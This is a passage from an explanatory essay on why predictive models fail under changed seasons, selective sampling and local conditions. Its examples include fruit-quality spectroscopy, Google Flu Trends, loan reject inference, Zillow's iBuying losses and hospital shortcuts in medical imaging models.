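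For mangoes, *Robust NIRS models for non-destructive prediction of postharvest fruit ripeness and quality* (Rungpichayapichet, Mahayothee and colleagues) also reports high errors when models from a single harvest year were applied to other years, and much better predictions when models combined data from two or three years. *Achieving robustness across season, location and cultivar for a NIRS model* (Anderson, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) used 4,675 samples from four seasons, ten cultivars and two growing regions, and kept the whole fourth season for the final test. On that season, a single linear model for all mangoes had an error of 1.01 percentage points of dry matter. Separate models for each cultivar or physiological stage (how far the fruit had developed) reduced this to 0.88.

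In a second paper under the same title, Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained on 10,243 samples from three seasons and tested on 1,448 from a fourth. The single linear model again had an error of 1.01, while the best combination of more flexible models had an error of 0.84. The choice of method matters once the sample covers several seasons, but the comparison used only one test season, and a different fourth season could have changed the ranking of the methods.

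### Why season comes first for mandarins and not for mangoes

For the mandarins, a new season worsened predictions far more than a new locality did. For the mangoes, Anderson and colleagues found that physiological stage affected performance more than cultivar, year or region did. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Guthrie fitted a formula to one year's data and tested it on other years. The mango researchers pooled several seasons and estimated how much each factor contributed to the model's performance. A model already trained on three different years is less likely to perform badly in a fourth.

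A factor also matters more when it varies more. The mandarins were all one variety, and the growers had picked them for sale, presumably at a similar ripeness. The mangoes came from ten cultivars and were at different stages of development. If the mandarin study had included green fruit, ripeness might well have ranked higher.

Ripeness may also be one of the ways in which a season has its effect. If a warm year makes fruit mature early, a study that records the stage of development will credit some of the difference to the stage, and a study that doesn't will credit all of it to the year. (Writing down the season had a similar effect on the papaya buyer's figures.)

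Earlier mandarin studies, for which Guthrie calculated the same statistic, even show the reverse, with larger errors across growing regions than across seasons. One set of Japanese results gives a signal-to-noise value of 20 across seasons, with a mean error of 0.58 points, and another study gives 7 across growing regions, with a mean error of 0.81. In Wedding (2018), *The Non-Invasive Assessment of Avocado Maturity and Quality*, both season and region reduced accuracy, and adding fruit from more seasons or more regions to the training sample helped. Three or four seasons per study are too few to establish whether season or place generally matters more. The evidence that a single harvest is an unsafe basis for a formula is much stronger, since it comes from four kinds of fruit and several research groups.

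### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is probably the most famous example of a model that learned from too few seasons, though it had other faults too. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures with a delay of a week or two, and Google hoped to be faster by counting its users' search queries.

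Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They checked how closely the weekly popularity of each of 50 million common search terms followed the CDC's figures, which covered 128 weeks in nine regions, or 1,152 data points. The model used the 45 terms that together fitted best.

With so many terms to choose from, some will fit by chance. How well they fit depends on the effective sample size. If the 1,152 figures had been independent, the best of 50 million random terms would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 with them, too weak to be mistaken for a flu signal. But the effective sample was much smaller, because flu figures rise and fall smoothly, the nine regions have their winters at the same time, and the 128 weeks contained only four flu seasons. If the data held only as much information as 20 independent figures, the best random term would reach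 a correlation of about 0.9.

Other terms matched because they rise every winter, as flu does. Searches for high school basketball are one example. Google's researchers noticed such terms and removed them by hand. This works for basketball, but some seasonal terms look related to flu. Many people search for cough remedies in January because they have a cold. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (*Science*, 2014), David Lazer and colleagues called the first version of the project "part flu detector, part winter detector".

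Google had tested the model on later data, from March 2007 to May 2008, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Testing on later data is usually a sound precaution, but here it could not reveal the problem. Flu arrived in winter that year too, so a model that only detected winter would also have done well.

The exception came in the spring of 2009, when a new strain of influenza, H1N1 or swine flu, began to spread out of season. The model's estimates for the first wave were much too low. Its dependence on winter is a good explanation, but may not be the only one. In a 2011 assessment, Samantha Cook and colleagues at Google and the CDC found that people also searched differently during the pandemic, making fewer of the searches about complications that the first version relied on. A summer outbreak in the training data would have prepared the model for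 both changes, but there was none, and four more ordinary winters of data would not have helped.

Google replaced the model in September 2009 with a version that took the pandemic into account. The later errors went in the opposite direction: according to Lazer and colleagues, the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 on, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Heavy news coverage of flu that winter may have led people who were not ill to search for it. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this explains two years of overestimates, and think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google began suggesting additional search terms in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu searches from the same number of patients.

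In this second failure, the link between searches and illness drifted, partly because of Google's own actions, so a longer training record would not have prevented it. This explanation is still an inference, because outsiders could not rerun the old search engine to compare. Some of the seasonal fault also seems to have remained, since the size and direction of the errors still varied with the time of year. Three-week-old CDC figures estimated current flu better than Google's model did. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

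### How far back should a sample go?

Seasonal variation is a reason to collect many years, and drift is a reason to discard the old ones. Suppose that the share of tasty fruit in the wet season varies between years by 10 points, as before, but also falls by two points a year. The buyer uses the average of the last k years as a forecast for the next, and tastes enough fruit each year for sampling error to be negligible. The average lags behind the trend by (k + 1)/2 years, or k + 1 points, so apart from next year's own luck

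squared error = (k + 1)² + 100/k

With one year of data, the typical error is 10.2 points. It falls to 7.0, the lowest possible, with three years and rises to 11.4 with ten. Without the drift, ten years of data would have reduced the error to 3.2. The buyer could also fit a trend line, but would have to estimate its slope from the same few years.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how quickly different kinds of neural network lose accuracy under lasting drift. One of their datasets contains 37,921 portraits from American high school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to tell whether a pupil is male or female. They trained each network on all portraits up to a given year and tested it on later ones, repeating this for a series of cut-off years. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local details, did best on portraits from the period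 where their training ended, with about 93% correct, but averaged 79% on later years, a loss of about 14 points. A small, simpler network that treats the picture as a plain list of numbers lost only 7.1 points, but it started at 69%.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details which make a network accurate in one period, such as those tied to hairstyles, are the first to go out of date. The portraits support this only in part. Guessing would get about half of them right. The simple network started 19 points above chance and lost 36% of that lead, while the convolutional networks started 43 points above chance and lost 32%. The convolutional networks also remained far more accurate on average over the later years, so they are still the better choice, at least until the portraits are so distant in time that every model is close to guessing. The networks also differ in size, which Holzinger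 and Colletti acknowledge complicates the comparison.

The amount of accuracy lost to drift also depends on the task. When models in the same study predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, those that fitted the training years most closely again tended to lose the most. When models sorted abstracts of scientific preprints by subject, most lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. Topics are fairly easy to recognise from vocabulary, and the pretrained language model behind these classifiers already covered most of that vocabulary.

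Seasons and drift both affect the pictures that wildlife cameras take. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected pictures from 546 cameras that had each stood in one place for at least six months. They cut each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days, trained on everything up to the end of one interval and tested on the next. They began with BioCLIP 2, a model that recognises more than 800,000 species. Without further training, it was over 90% accurate at 161 of the cameras but only 50–80% accurate at 162 others.

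Adding pictures from the site itself should help, and at first it did the opposite. Jeon and colleagues compared several ways of doing it on 20 cameras:

| Training on the camera's own pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on all past intervals | 53.2% |
| Improved training on all past intervals | 82.2% |
| Improved training on all intervals, including later ones | 90.4% |

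Ordinary training made the model worse at all 20 cameras. The change of season was only part of the cause, since ordinary training still did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras when Jeon and colleagues used pictures from the whole period. The imbalance between species also contributed, because the two most common species account for about 71% of the pictures at a typical camera, which leaves very few examples of the rest. The improved method gives rare species more weight and adjusts only a small part of the network, so that the model loses less of what it had already learned.

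The remaining gap of about eight points, from 82.2% to 90.4%, is a better measure of the performance lost by not training on later pictures. It probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the model trained on all intervals also had more pictures to learn from. Jeon and colleagues attribute most of the gap to changes between intervals, as vegetation, light and weather alter the background and animals come and go.

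For eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, they also stopped training early and tested the model on all later intervals. A model trained on the first quarter of the record was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% for one with no training on the site. Accuracy rose to 77.8% after half of the record and 82.7% after three quarters. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the models trained on more of the record were tested on fewer intervals, but they fit the idea that training on part of a seasonal cycle can make a model less accurate than not training on the site at all.

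Jeon and colleagues point out that an older version of a model may do better than the newest one on the next interval, because that interval may resemble an earlier season more than it resembles the interval just past. They also tried to predict, before seeing the next interval, whether an update would help or harm. Two simple signals, one of them the model's own confidence, did about as well as random guessing.

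## Choice of seller: samples filtered by someone's decision

Unlike a season, which affects all the fruit on sale at once, a seller decides about each papaya separately and may know something about its taste that the buyer doesn't. The sample and the target can therefore differ even if they come from the same market in the same week.

Let s = 1 if a papaya is on display, where the buyer can taste it, and s = 0 if the seller has kept it back. The buyer wants to know P(tasty | soft), but can only estimate P(tasty | soft, s = 1) from the papayas on display. Selection is the process that determines s.

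Suppose half of all soft papayas are tasty. One seller knows which trees bear watery fruit and throws away 80% of the bad soft papayas but none of the tasty ones. Out of every 100 soft papayas, 50 tasty and 10 bad ones reach the display, so 50/60, or 83%, of the soft papayas on display are tasty. The buyer learns that soft means tasty. The rule keeps working at this stall, but it is wrong about half of the soft papayas sold by someone who displays everything.

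The effect of the filter is easiest to see in odds:

odds on display = odds in the crop × (share of tasty fruit displayed / share of bad fruit displayed)

Here the odds in the crop are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 1/0.2, so the odds on display are 5 to 1. The buyer sees only the odds on display, which would be the same for a seller who discards nothing but whose soft fruit is 83% tasty. The buyer therefore can't tell the two sellers apart by tasting more of the displayed fruit. They would have to find out how much of each kind of fruit the seller throws away, or taste some of the discarded fruit.

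### Three kinds of missing label

Statisticians treat this as a problem of missing data, since the discarded papayas have a taste that the buyer never records. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, use the standard classification by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, which depends on what the decision to observe a case is related to. With x for the recorded features and y for the label:

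- Labels are missing completely at random if P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1), so that every case has the same chance of being observed.
- They are missing at random if P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x). The chance may depend on the recorded features, but among cases with the same features it has nothing to do with the label.
- They are missing not at random if P(s = 1 | x, y) ≠ P(s = 1 | x), so that the label still matters after one has taken the features into account.

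For example, four sellers have the same crop. Half of the fruit is soft, and 50% of the soft fruit is tasty, compared with 20% of the firm fruit.

| What the seller keeps back | Labels are missing | Soft share of display | Soft fruit that is tasty | Firm fruit that is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| A random half of everything | completely at random | 50% | 50% | 20% |
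| 80% of soft fruit, good or bad | at random, given softness | 17% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% of bad soft fruit | not at random | 38% | 83% | 20% |

"At random" is a confusing name for what the third seller does, because he deliberately removes soft fruit, perhaps because it bruises. But he doesn't consider taste, so only the mix of inputs changes. This is a covariate shift, which weighting can often repair. The fourth seller changes the link between softness and taste, so weighting by softness cannot bring the 83% back to 50%.

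The classification depends on which columns the buyer records, as it did with the season. Suppose 80% of bad soft papayas smell sour, no tasty ones do, and the fourth seller throws out everything sour. If the buyer also records smell, the labels are missing at random, and the buyer's finding that 83% of soft, fresh-smelling papayas are tasty holds at every stall. The notebook still contains no sour fruit, but a buyer who finds a sour papaya elsewhere can at least recognize it as a new kind.

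### Heckman's correction

In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for a filter without seeing what it removed. His method models the outcome and the decision together, and uses the pattern of decisions to estimate how unusual the observed cases are.

For example, suppose a buyer wants to know the average sweetness of a seller's whole crop, in which sweetness has a standard deviation of 2 points. The seller has a private impression of each papaya, which has a correlation of 0.5 with its sweetness, and displays the papayas that seem best. If sweetness and impression are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), then

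average on display = average of the crop + 0.5 × 2 × λ

where λ is how far the displayed fruit lies above the average impression, in standard deviations. It depends only on the share of the crop on display. It is 0.8 if the seller displays the best half and 1.4 if the seller displays the best fifth.

The buyer doesn't know the correlation, but can estimate its effect from the displayed fruit alone if the size of the stall varies. Suppose the seller has room for half the crop on some days and a fifth on others, and the displayed fruit averages 12.8 points of sweetness on the roomy days and 13.4 on the cramped ones. λ is 0.6 higher on the cramped days and sweetness is 0.6 points higher, so each unit of λ adds one point. Selection therefore accounts for 0.8 points on the roomy days, and the crop as a whole averages 12.0.

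In practice, the analyst first fits a model of who gets selected, using the features of all cases, observed or not. This model gives a value of λ for each observed case, which the analyst adds as an extra column when fitting the outcome.

The method requires some information about the cases that were left out, at least their number and usually their features. The normal distribution must also be about right, because the 0.8 and the 1.4 are derived from it. In practice, the method also requires a factor that affects selection but not the outcome, such as the size of the stall. If the stall is cramped mainly after rain, when the fruit is watery, part of the effect of rain will be wrongly attributed to selection. If no such factor varies, the analyst can still do the calculation, but the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the bell curve, which is hard to confirm from the data.

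### Loans that nobody made

A lender filters its own training sample. It scores each applicant's risk of default, lends to those who score well and later learns whether they repaid. It never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, yet it will also use its next scoring model on people like them.

If a lender decides by the score alone and keeps every feature that went into it, the labels are missing at random. Kozodoi and colleagues describe several ways this condition can fail. An employee may turn down an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment that is not in the data, or a privacy rule may forbid the use of a feature that an earlier score relied on. In both cases the decision depended on information that is unavailable to the new model. In practice it is hard to tell whether a lender's labels are missing at random, because checking would require the information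 that is absent.

The data come from Monedo, a company that made small loans to customers in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The file has 2,409 features for each applicant, from income to the number of clicks on the application form. Monedo scored applicants, accepting 39,579 and rejecting 18,047. It also approved 1,967 applications at random, without looking at the score. These random approvals make the study valuable because they include people the lender would normally have rejected, which allows a fair test. Of the accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of the random approvals.

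These figures are not quite consistent. Even if every rejected applicant in the file had defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%. According to the paper, Monedo usually accepted 20–40% of applicants, but the acceptance rate in the file is 69%, so the file probably leaves out many rejections. If the random approvals also came from a different period, some of the gap between 39% and 66% is unrelated to scoring.

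A lender without random approvals would normally test a new model on accepted applicants kept out of training. Kozodoi and colleagues compared the results of such tests with the model's real performance on the random approvals. They measured, among other things, the AUC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC from the test on accepted applicants was typically off by 0.12, a large error for a model whose real AUC is about 0.80. The test's estimate of the default rate among applicants the model would approve was also off, by 3.6 percentage points on a true rate of about 24%. The error was much larger in a simulation, where the estimated default rate was about 1% and the real one was 21%.

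Kozodoi and colleagues describe the ordinary estimates as too optimistic. In the simulation, this is clear for the default rate but less clear for the AUC. The 0.12 is an average absolute error, so it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Accepted applicants also resemble each other, which can make them harder to rank than the full range of applicants.

Their own evaluation method includes the rejected applicants. It draws a random outcome for each of them, using the risk an earlier model assigned as the probability, and calculates the new model's performance on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The typical error fell from 0.12 to 0.01 for the AUC and from 3.6 to 1.3 points for the default rate. The earlier model's risks are themselves biased, but in the simulation even very poor guesses of the risks gave a better estimate of performance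 than leaving the rejected applicants out.

Guessing the missing outcomes helps much less in training. Lenders call this reject inference, and Kozodoi and colleagues compared several versions of it on the random approvals, along with two models based on Heckman's idea:

| How the training sample treats rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
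| Counts them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model for yes-or-no outcomes | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model with a flexible outcome model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Adds guessed outcomes for selected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Their own method, in the last row, first sets aside the rejected applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, since predictions about them would be unreliable, and those who resemble them most, since they would add little. A simple model then predicts outcomes for the rest, and the method keeps only the most confident predictions. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged sample, and the process repeats until the corrected evaluation stops improving. In the simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selection. The best versions labelled less than a tenth of the rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made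 the mix of applicants representative, but the models were worse because so many labels were wrong.

If Kozodoi and colleagues are right about Monedo, Heckman's approach had little to correct there. Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, which suggests that the labels were mostly missing at random. The simpler of the two models also performed poorly with so many features. In the simulation, the researchers could let hidden information influence decisions, and the Heckman model did better than their own once employees overrode more than about a fifth of the automatic decisions. The results from one automated lender are therefore not enough reason to reject the method.

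The paper estimates that better evaluation adds $29.27 of profit on an average loan of $375, or about 8% of the amount lent, while better training adds $2.97. Evaluation matters more because it affects how many people the lender accepts, and a lender that underestimates defaults will accept too many. The 8% figure assumes loan terms taken from American statistics and a loss of half the money owed when a borrower defaults. The same analysis also gives the largest gain as 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be only about $21 on a $375 loan. The finding that evaluation matters more than training seems more reliable than either dollar estimate.

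### When the owner decides whether to sell

Selection can also happen after training. Suppose a company buys houses at prices set by an algorithm, which learned from a perfectly representative sample of sales. Its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. The company offers each owner exactly the estimated price. If the owners know what their houses are worth and sell only when the offer is too high, the company buys the half of the houses that it has overvalued. Its average overpayment is

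5% × √(2/π) = 5% × 0.80 = 4.0%

(0.80 is the value of λ for the best half of the papayas.) A held-out test on all houses would correctly show an average error of zero, because the bias appears only among houses whose owners accept. Economists call this adverse selection.

Lowering every offer by the same percentage reduces the overpayment but cannot turn it into a profit, since an informed owner will still accept only an offer above the true value:

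| Offer compared with the estimate | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 7% higher | 92% | 7.8% |
| The same | 50% | 4.0% |
| 5% lower | 16% | 2.6% |
| 10% lower | 2% | 1.9% |

The company can make money only from owners who value something besides the price. Suppose an owner in a hurry will accept 5% less than the house is worth, and the company sets its offers 5% below its estimates. The owner again sells whenever the estimate is too high, but the company now pays on average 1% less than the house is worth.

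Such companies exist and are known as iBuyers. They make an offer within hours, hold the house for a few months and resell it. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied their purchases between 2013 and 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. On average, the iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses in the same area and quarter, or about $9,000 less on a typical house, and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers got. Buchak and colleagues think faults missing from the data are unlikely to explain the low purchase price, because the same faults should have lowered the resale price, and iBuyers rarely renovated. They conclude that the owners accepted less in exchange for a quick sale.

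The iBuyers also avoided houses that were hard to price. Buchak and colleagues measured this difficulty by fitting a simple model to sales from before 2013, when there were no iBuyers, and checking which kinds of house it priced least accurately. The iBuyers bought almost nothing from the hardest quarter. They preferred fairly new houses of a standard type and avoided those likely to sell slowly, although the owners of slow-selling houses have the most to gain from a quick sale. Recorded features, area and date explained over 80% of the variation in price among the houses they traded, compared with 68% for other sales. The unexplained variation includes the effects of things like the view or a neglected house next door, which an owner knows about but which are usually missing from an algorithm's data.

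iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they bought, whereas harmless pricing errors should have averaged out. This is better evidence of adverse selection than the fact that iBuyers avoid such houses, because a company might avoid them simply to limit its risk.

### Why Zillow stopped buying houses

On 2 November 2021, the American property website Zillow announced that it would close its iBuying business, Zillow Offers. It also wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, the write-downs for 2021 totalled $407.9 million and the division lost $881 million before tax. That loss includes salaries, interest and the cost of closing down, so it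 does not measure how badly the algorithm priced houses.

Zillow's losses, often blamed on its algorithm, could have had at least three causes: owners who knew more than the company, a wrong forecast of future prices, and managers who chose to pay more than the algorithm advised.

There are good reasons to suspect adverse selection. In Buchak and colleagues' model, an iBuyer does badly when houses sell very fast, because owners of good houses have little reason to accept a discount for speed. When the typical selling time in the model is about 30 days, roughly 80% of the houses the iBuyer judges to be sound have hidden faults. In June 2021 the typical listed house found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. In a revised version of their paper, Buchak and colleagues say these conditions were ripe for adverse selection, but they decline to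 speculate about the precise reason for Zillow's losses.

Zillow's published errors were also large enough to allow this. According to the filing, the median error of its public price estimates was 2.65% for houses listed for sale and 7.26% for others. If the errors were normally distributed, informed owners could have cost the company about 3% of the price on listed houses and 9% on others. Zillow Offers had its own pricing analysts, so neither figure is an estimate of what it lost this way. They do show how much greater the risk is for a house without an asking price, as is usual when an owner sells directly to an iBuyer.

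Zillow itself blamed its forecasts. An iBuyer has to predict what a house will sell for some months later, and in the *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) Zillow's management said that it had missed "in both directions". The company's result per house went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth. Adverse selection only makes a buyer overpay, so it cannot explain the gain. But it could have been present throughout, with its effect hidden in the spring because prices rose faster than Zillow had predicted.

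A forecasting error is also especially costly for a company that buys many houses, because it affects all the houses bought in one quarter, just as a wet season affects all the papayas grown in it. If the company expects the whole market to rise by 5% and prices stay flat, buying more houses only makes the loss larger.

The market did change that year. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have been most active. The number sold was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year before, but growth later slowed to about 3%. The first figure exaggerates the boom, because sales were unusually low in May 2020, early in the pandemic. Neither figure shows that prices fell, but the slowdown in sales would still have made houses harder to resell at the price Zillow had in mind. The company's limited capacity to renovate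 and resell houses also delayed resales.

Buchak and colleagues note that other iBuyers in the same market seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021 while Zillow continued to expand. Amit Seru, one of the co-authors, said in an interview with Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, that Zillow had moved into less standard houses and had started to bid more for standard ones than its own model predicted.

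Investors who sued the company make a similar claim. According to the summary of their complaint in the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), Zillow started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its rivals, and managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% under it. In the simplified example above, a 7% increase raises acceptances from 50% to 92% and the average overpayment from 4.0% to 7.8%. If the allegation is true, part of the loss came from a decision to buy more houses and is weak evidence about the algorithm. The allegation remains unproven. The Ninth Circuit (2025) allowed the investors to sue as a group without deciding whether they are right, and in August 2026 Zillow (2026) was still asking the Supreme Court to review that ruling.

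On the public evidence, forecasting error in a changing market is the best explanation for the sudden swing from gain to loss. Zillow's next forecast was also wrong, this time too pessimistic, which supports this explanation. In November Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy, but the full-year write-downs imply only about $104 million for that quarter, and Zillow reported smaller losses on its houses than it had expected. Adverse selection and the higher bids probably made the losses larger, but the filings do not show by how much.

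Zillow's records of the offers that owners turned down could help to answer this. A wrong market forecast would equally affect all houses that received offers in the same city and month. If owners had selected against Zillow, the houses in that group whose owners refused would later have sold for more, relative to the offer, than the houses Zillow bought.

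## Local circumstances: patterns that hold only where they were learned

Even if the season stays the same and every seller displays the whole crop, a rule learned at one market can fail at the next. Suppose a buyer learned in a mountain valley that soft means tasty and now shops on the coast. The two places can differ in four ways.

The coast may have a different mix of papayas. Soft ones bruise on the road, so traders bring mostly firm ones, which taste the same as firm papayas in the valley. The buyer's rule is still the best available, but it is wrong more often, as it was when growers picked early.

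The base rate of infestation may differ between places. If the coast has more fruit flies, more of its papayas are infested, even though infested fruit looks the same in both places and so does sound fruit.

The relationship between input and label may also differ. A coastal variety might stay firm when ripe and soften only when overripe, so a rule that selects soft fruit would pick the worst ones.

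Equipment and habits can also affect the data. Suppose the buyer photographs papayas to train a program, and the valley stalls have yellow lamps while the coastal ones have white. The difference in lighting changes only the mix of inputs, and a program that ignored it would lose nothing. But the light also shows which market a papaya came from. If the valley has better fruit, yellow light predicts good taste, and the program will probably learn to use it.

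### One test in two valleys

Fruit flies leave a small puncture in the skin when they lay their eggs. Suppose the buyer finds a puncture on 80% of infested papayas and on 10% of sound ones. The test then has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of positive cases it catches) and a specificity of 90% (the share of negative cases it passes). As with the word that suggested spam, how far the buyer can trust a puncture depends on how common infestation is:

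| Out of 1,000 papayas | Valley with 30% infested | Valley with 5% infested |
|---|---|---|
| Infested, with a puncture | 240 | 40 |
| Sound, with a puncture | 70 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 77% | 30% |
| Share of all papayas classified correctly | 87% | 89.5% |

The test is the same in both valleys, but the second has far more sound fruit and far less infested fruit, so the test gives more false alarms and fewer true ones there. A buyer who looked only at the last row would think the test worked better in the second valley.

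A change in the base rate alone does not affect the AUC, because the AUC compares one random case of each kind, however many there are of either. If a model's AUC is clearly lower in a new place, something besides the base rate has changed.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Hospitals can differ in all four ways at once. An early demonstration of the consequences came from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network, of a type that was standard at the time, on the X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They then measured its AUC on X-rays they had kept out of training:

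| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Both single-hospital networks did worse at the other large hospital than at home. The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 at home to 0.717 at NIH, probably in part because the NIH X-rays were harder to classify, since even the network trained at NIH reached only 0.750 on them. The network trained elsewhere scored 0.033 below the local one on the NIH X-rays and 0.107 below it on the Mount Sinai X-rays. The Indiana figures are much less certain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

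The share of X-rays with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. These differences affected how often the alarms were right far more than they affected the AUC. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia at each hospital, the Mount Sinai network's alarms were right 48% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4% of the time at NIH. If only the base rate had changed, the NIH figure would have been about 2%, so the base rate explains nearly all of the fall.

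The hospitals also differed in their patients and their labels. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Software assigned Mount Sinai's labels from the radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two datasets used stricter criteria, so some of the difference between 34% and 1% comes from labelling.

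### How a hospital's mark becomes a shortcut

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined X-rays, but only 0.733 on one hospital's X-rays and 0.805 on the other's. The combined score was probably higher because the network could tell the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues trained another network solely to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 96% of Indiana's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH's X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process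 and compress the pictures.

Training favours any feature that reduces errors, and a mark that identifies the hospital does this when disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose a shadow on the lung is three times as common with pneumonia as without it. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, the shadow raises the probability to 61%. At NIH, it raises the probability from 1.2% to 3.5%. A network that can recognise the hospital will therefore make fewer errors if it scores the same shadow higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. These scores are correct as long as the X-rays keep coming from the same two hospitals and the disease rates stay the same.

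Testing on a random part of the same data will not reveal the shortcut, because the test X-rays have the same marks and the same disease rates. Across the two hospitals, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, or about 0.86 (Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for their test set). Within one hospital, the mark is the same on every X-ray, so it cannot help separate patients with pneumonia from those without it. A third hospital's X-rays may lack the mark, or they may look like Mount Sinai's even though few of its patients have pneumonia.

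To test this explanation, the researchers built five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia made up 5% of every sample, but they divided it differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
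| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two rates differed, the better the network seemed to perform on X-rays from the same hospitals. That finding is solid, but it is less certain that the network got worse elsewhere, because each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. In the original data, where the rates were also far apart, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three in Indiana.

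### Medical centres in pathology foundation models

The same kind of mark appears in much larger and more recent models. Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and often scanned. A pathology foundation model is a large network, trained on many of these scans, that turns each image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examines what these numbers represent by running ten such models on 2,000 small patches of tissue images from five cancer types and five medical centres.

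A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from these numbers with 93–99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, it was right about the centre 99.3% of the time and about the cancer type 83% of the time. Each model was also scored on the 50 patches most similar to each patch: the number with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, meaning that more of the similar patches shared the cancer type than the centre. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor's 0.84.

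The centre also influenced the mistakes. For breast and colon cancer, de Jong and colleagues examined cases where a classifier that relies on the most similar patches chose the wrong type. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the misleading patches would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches did. They doubt that anyone can fully remove this influence afterwards, because patients also differ between centres, so information about the centre overlaps with information about disease.

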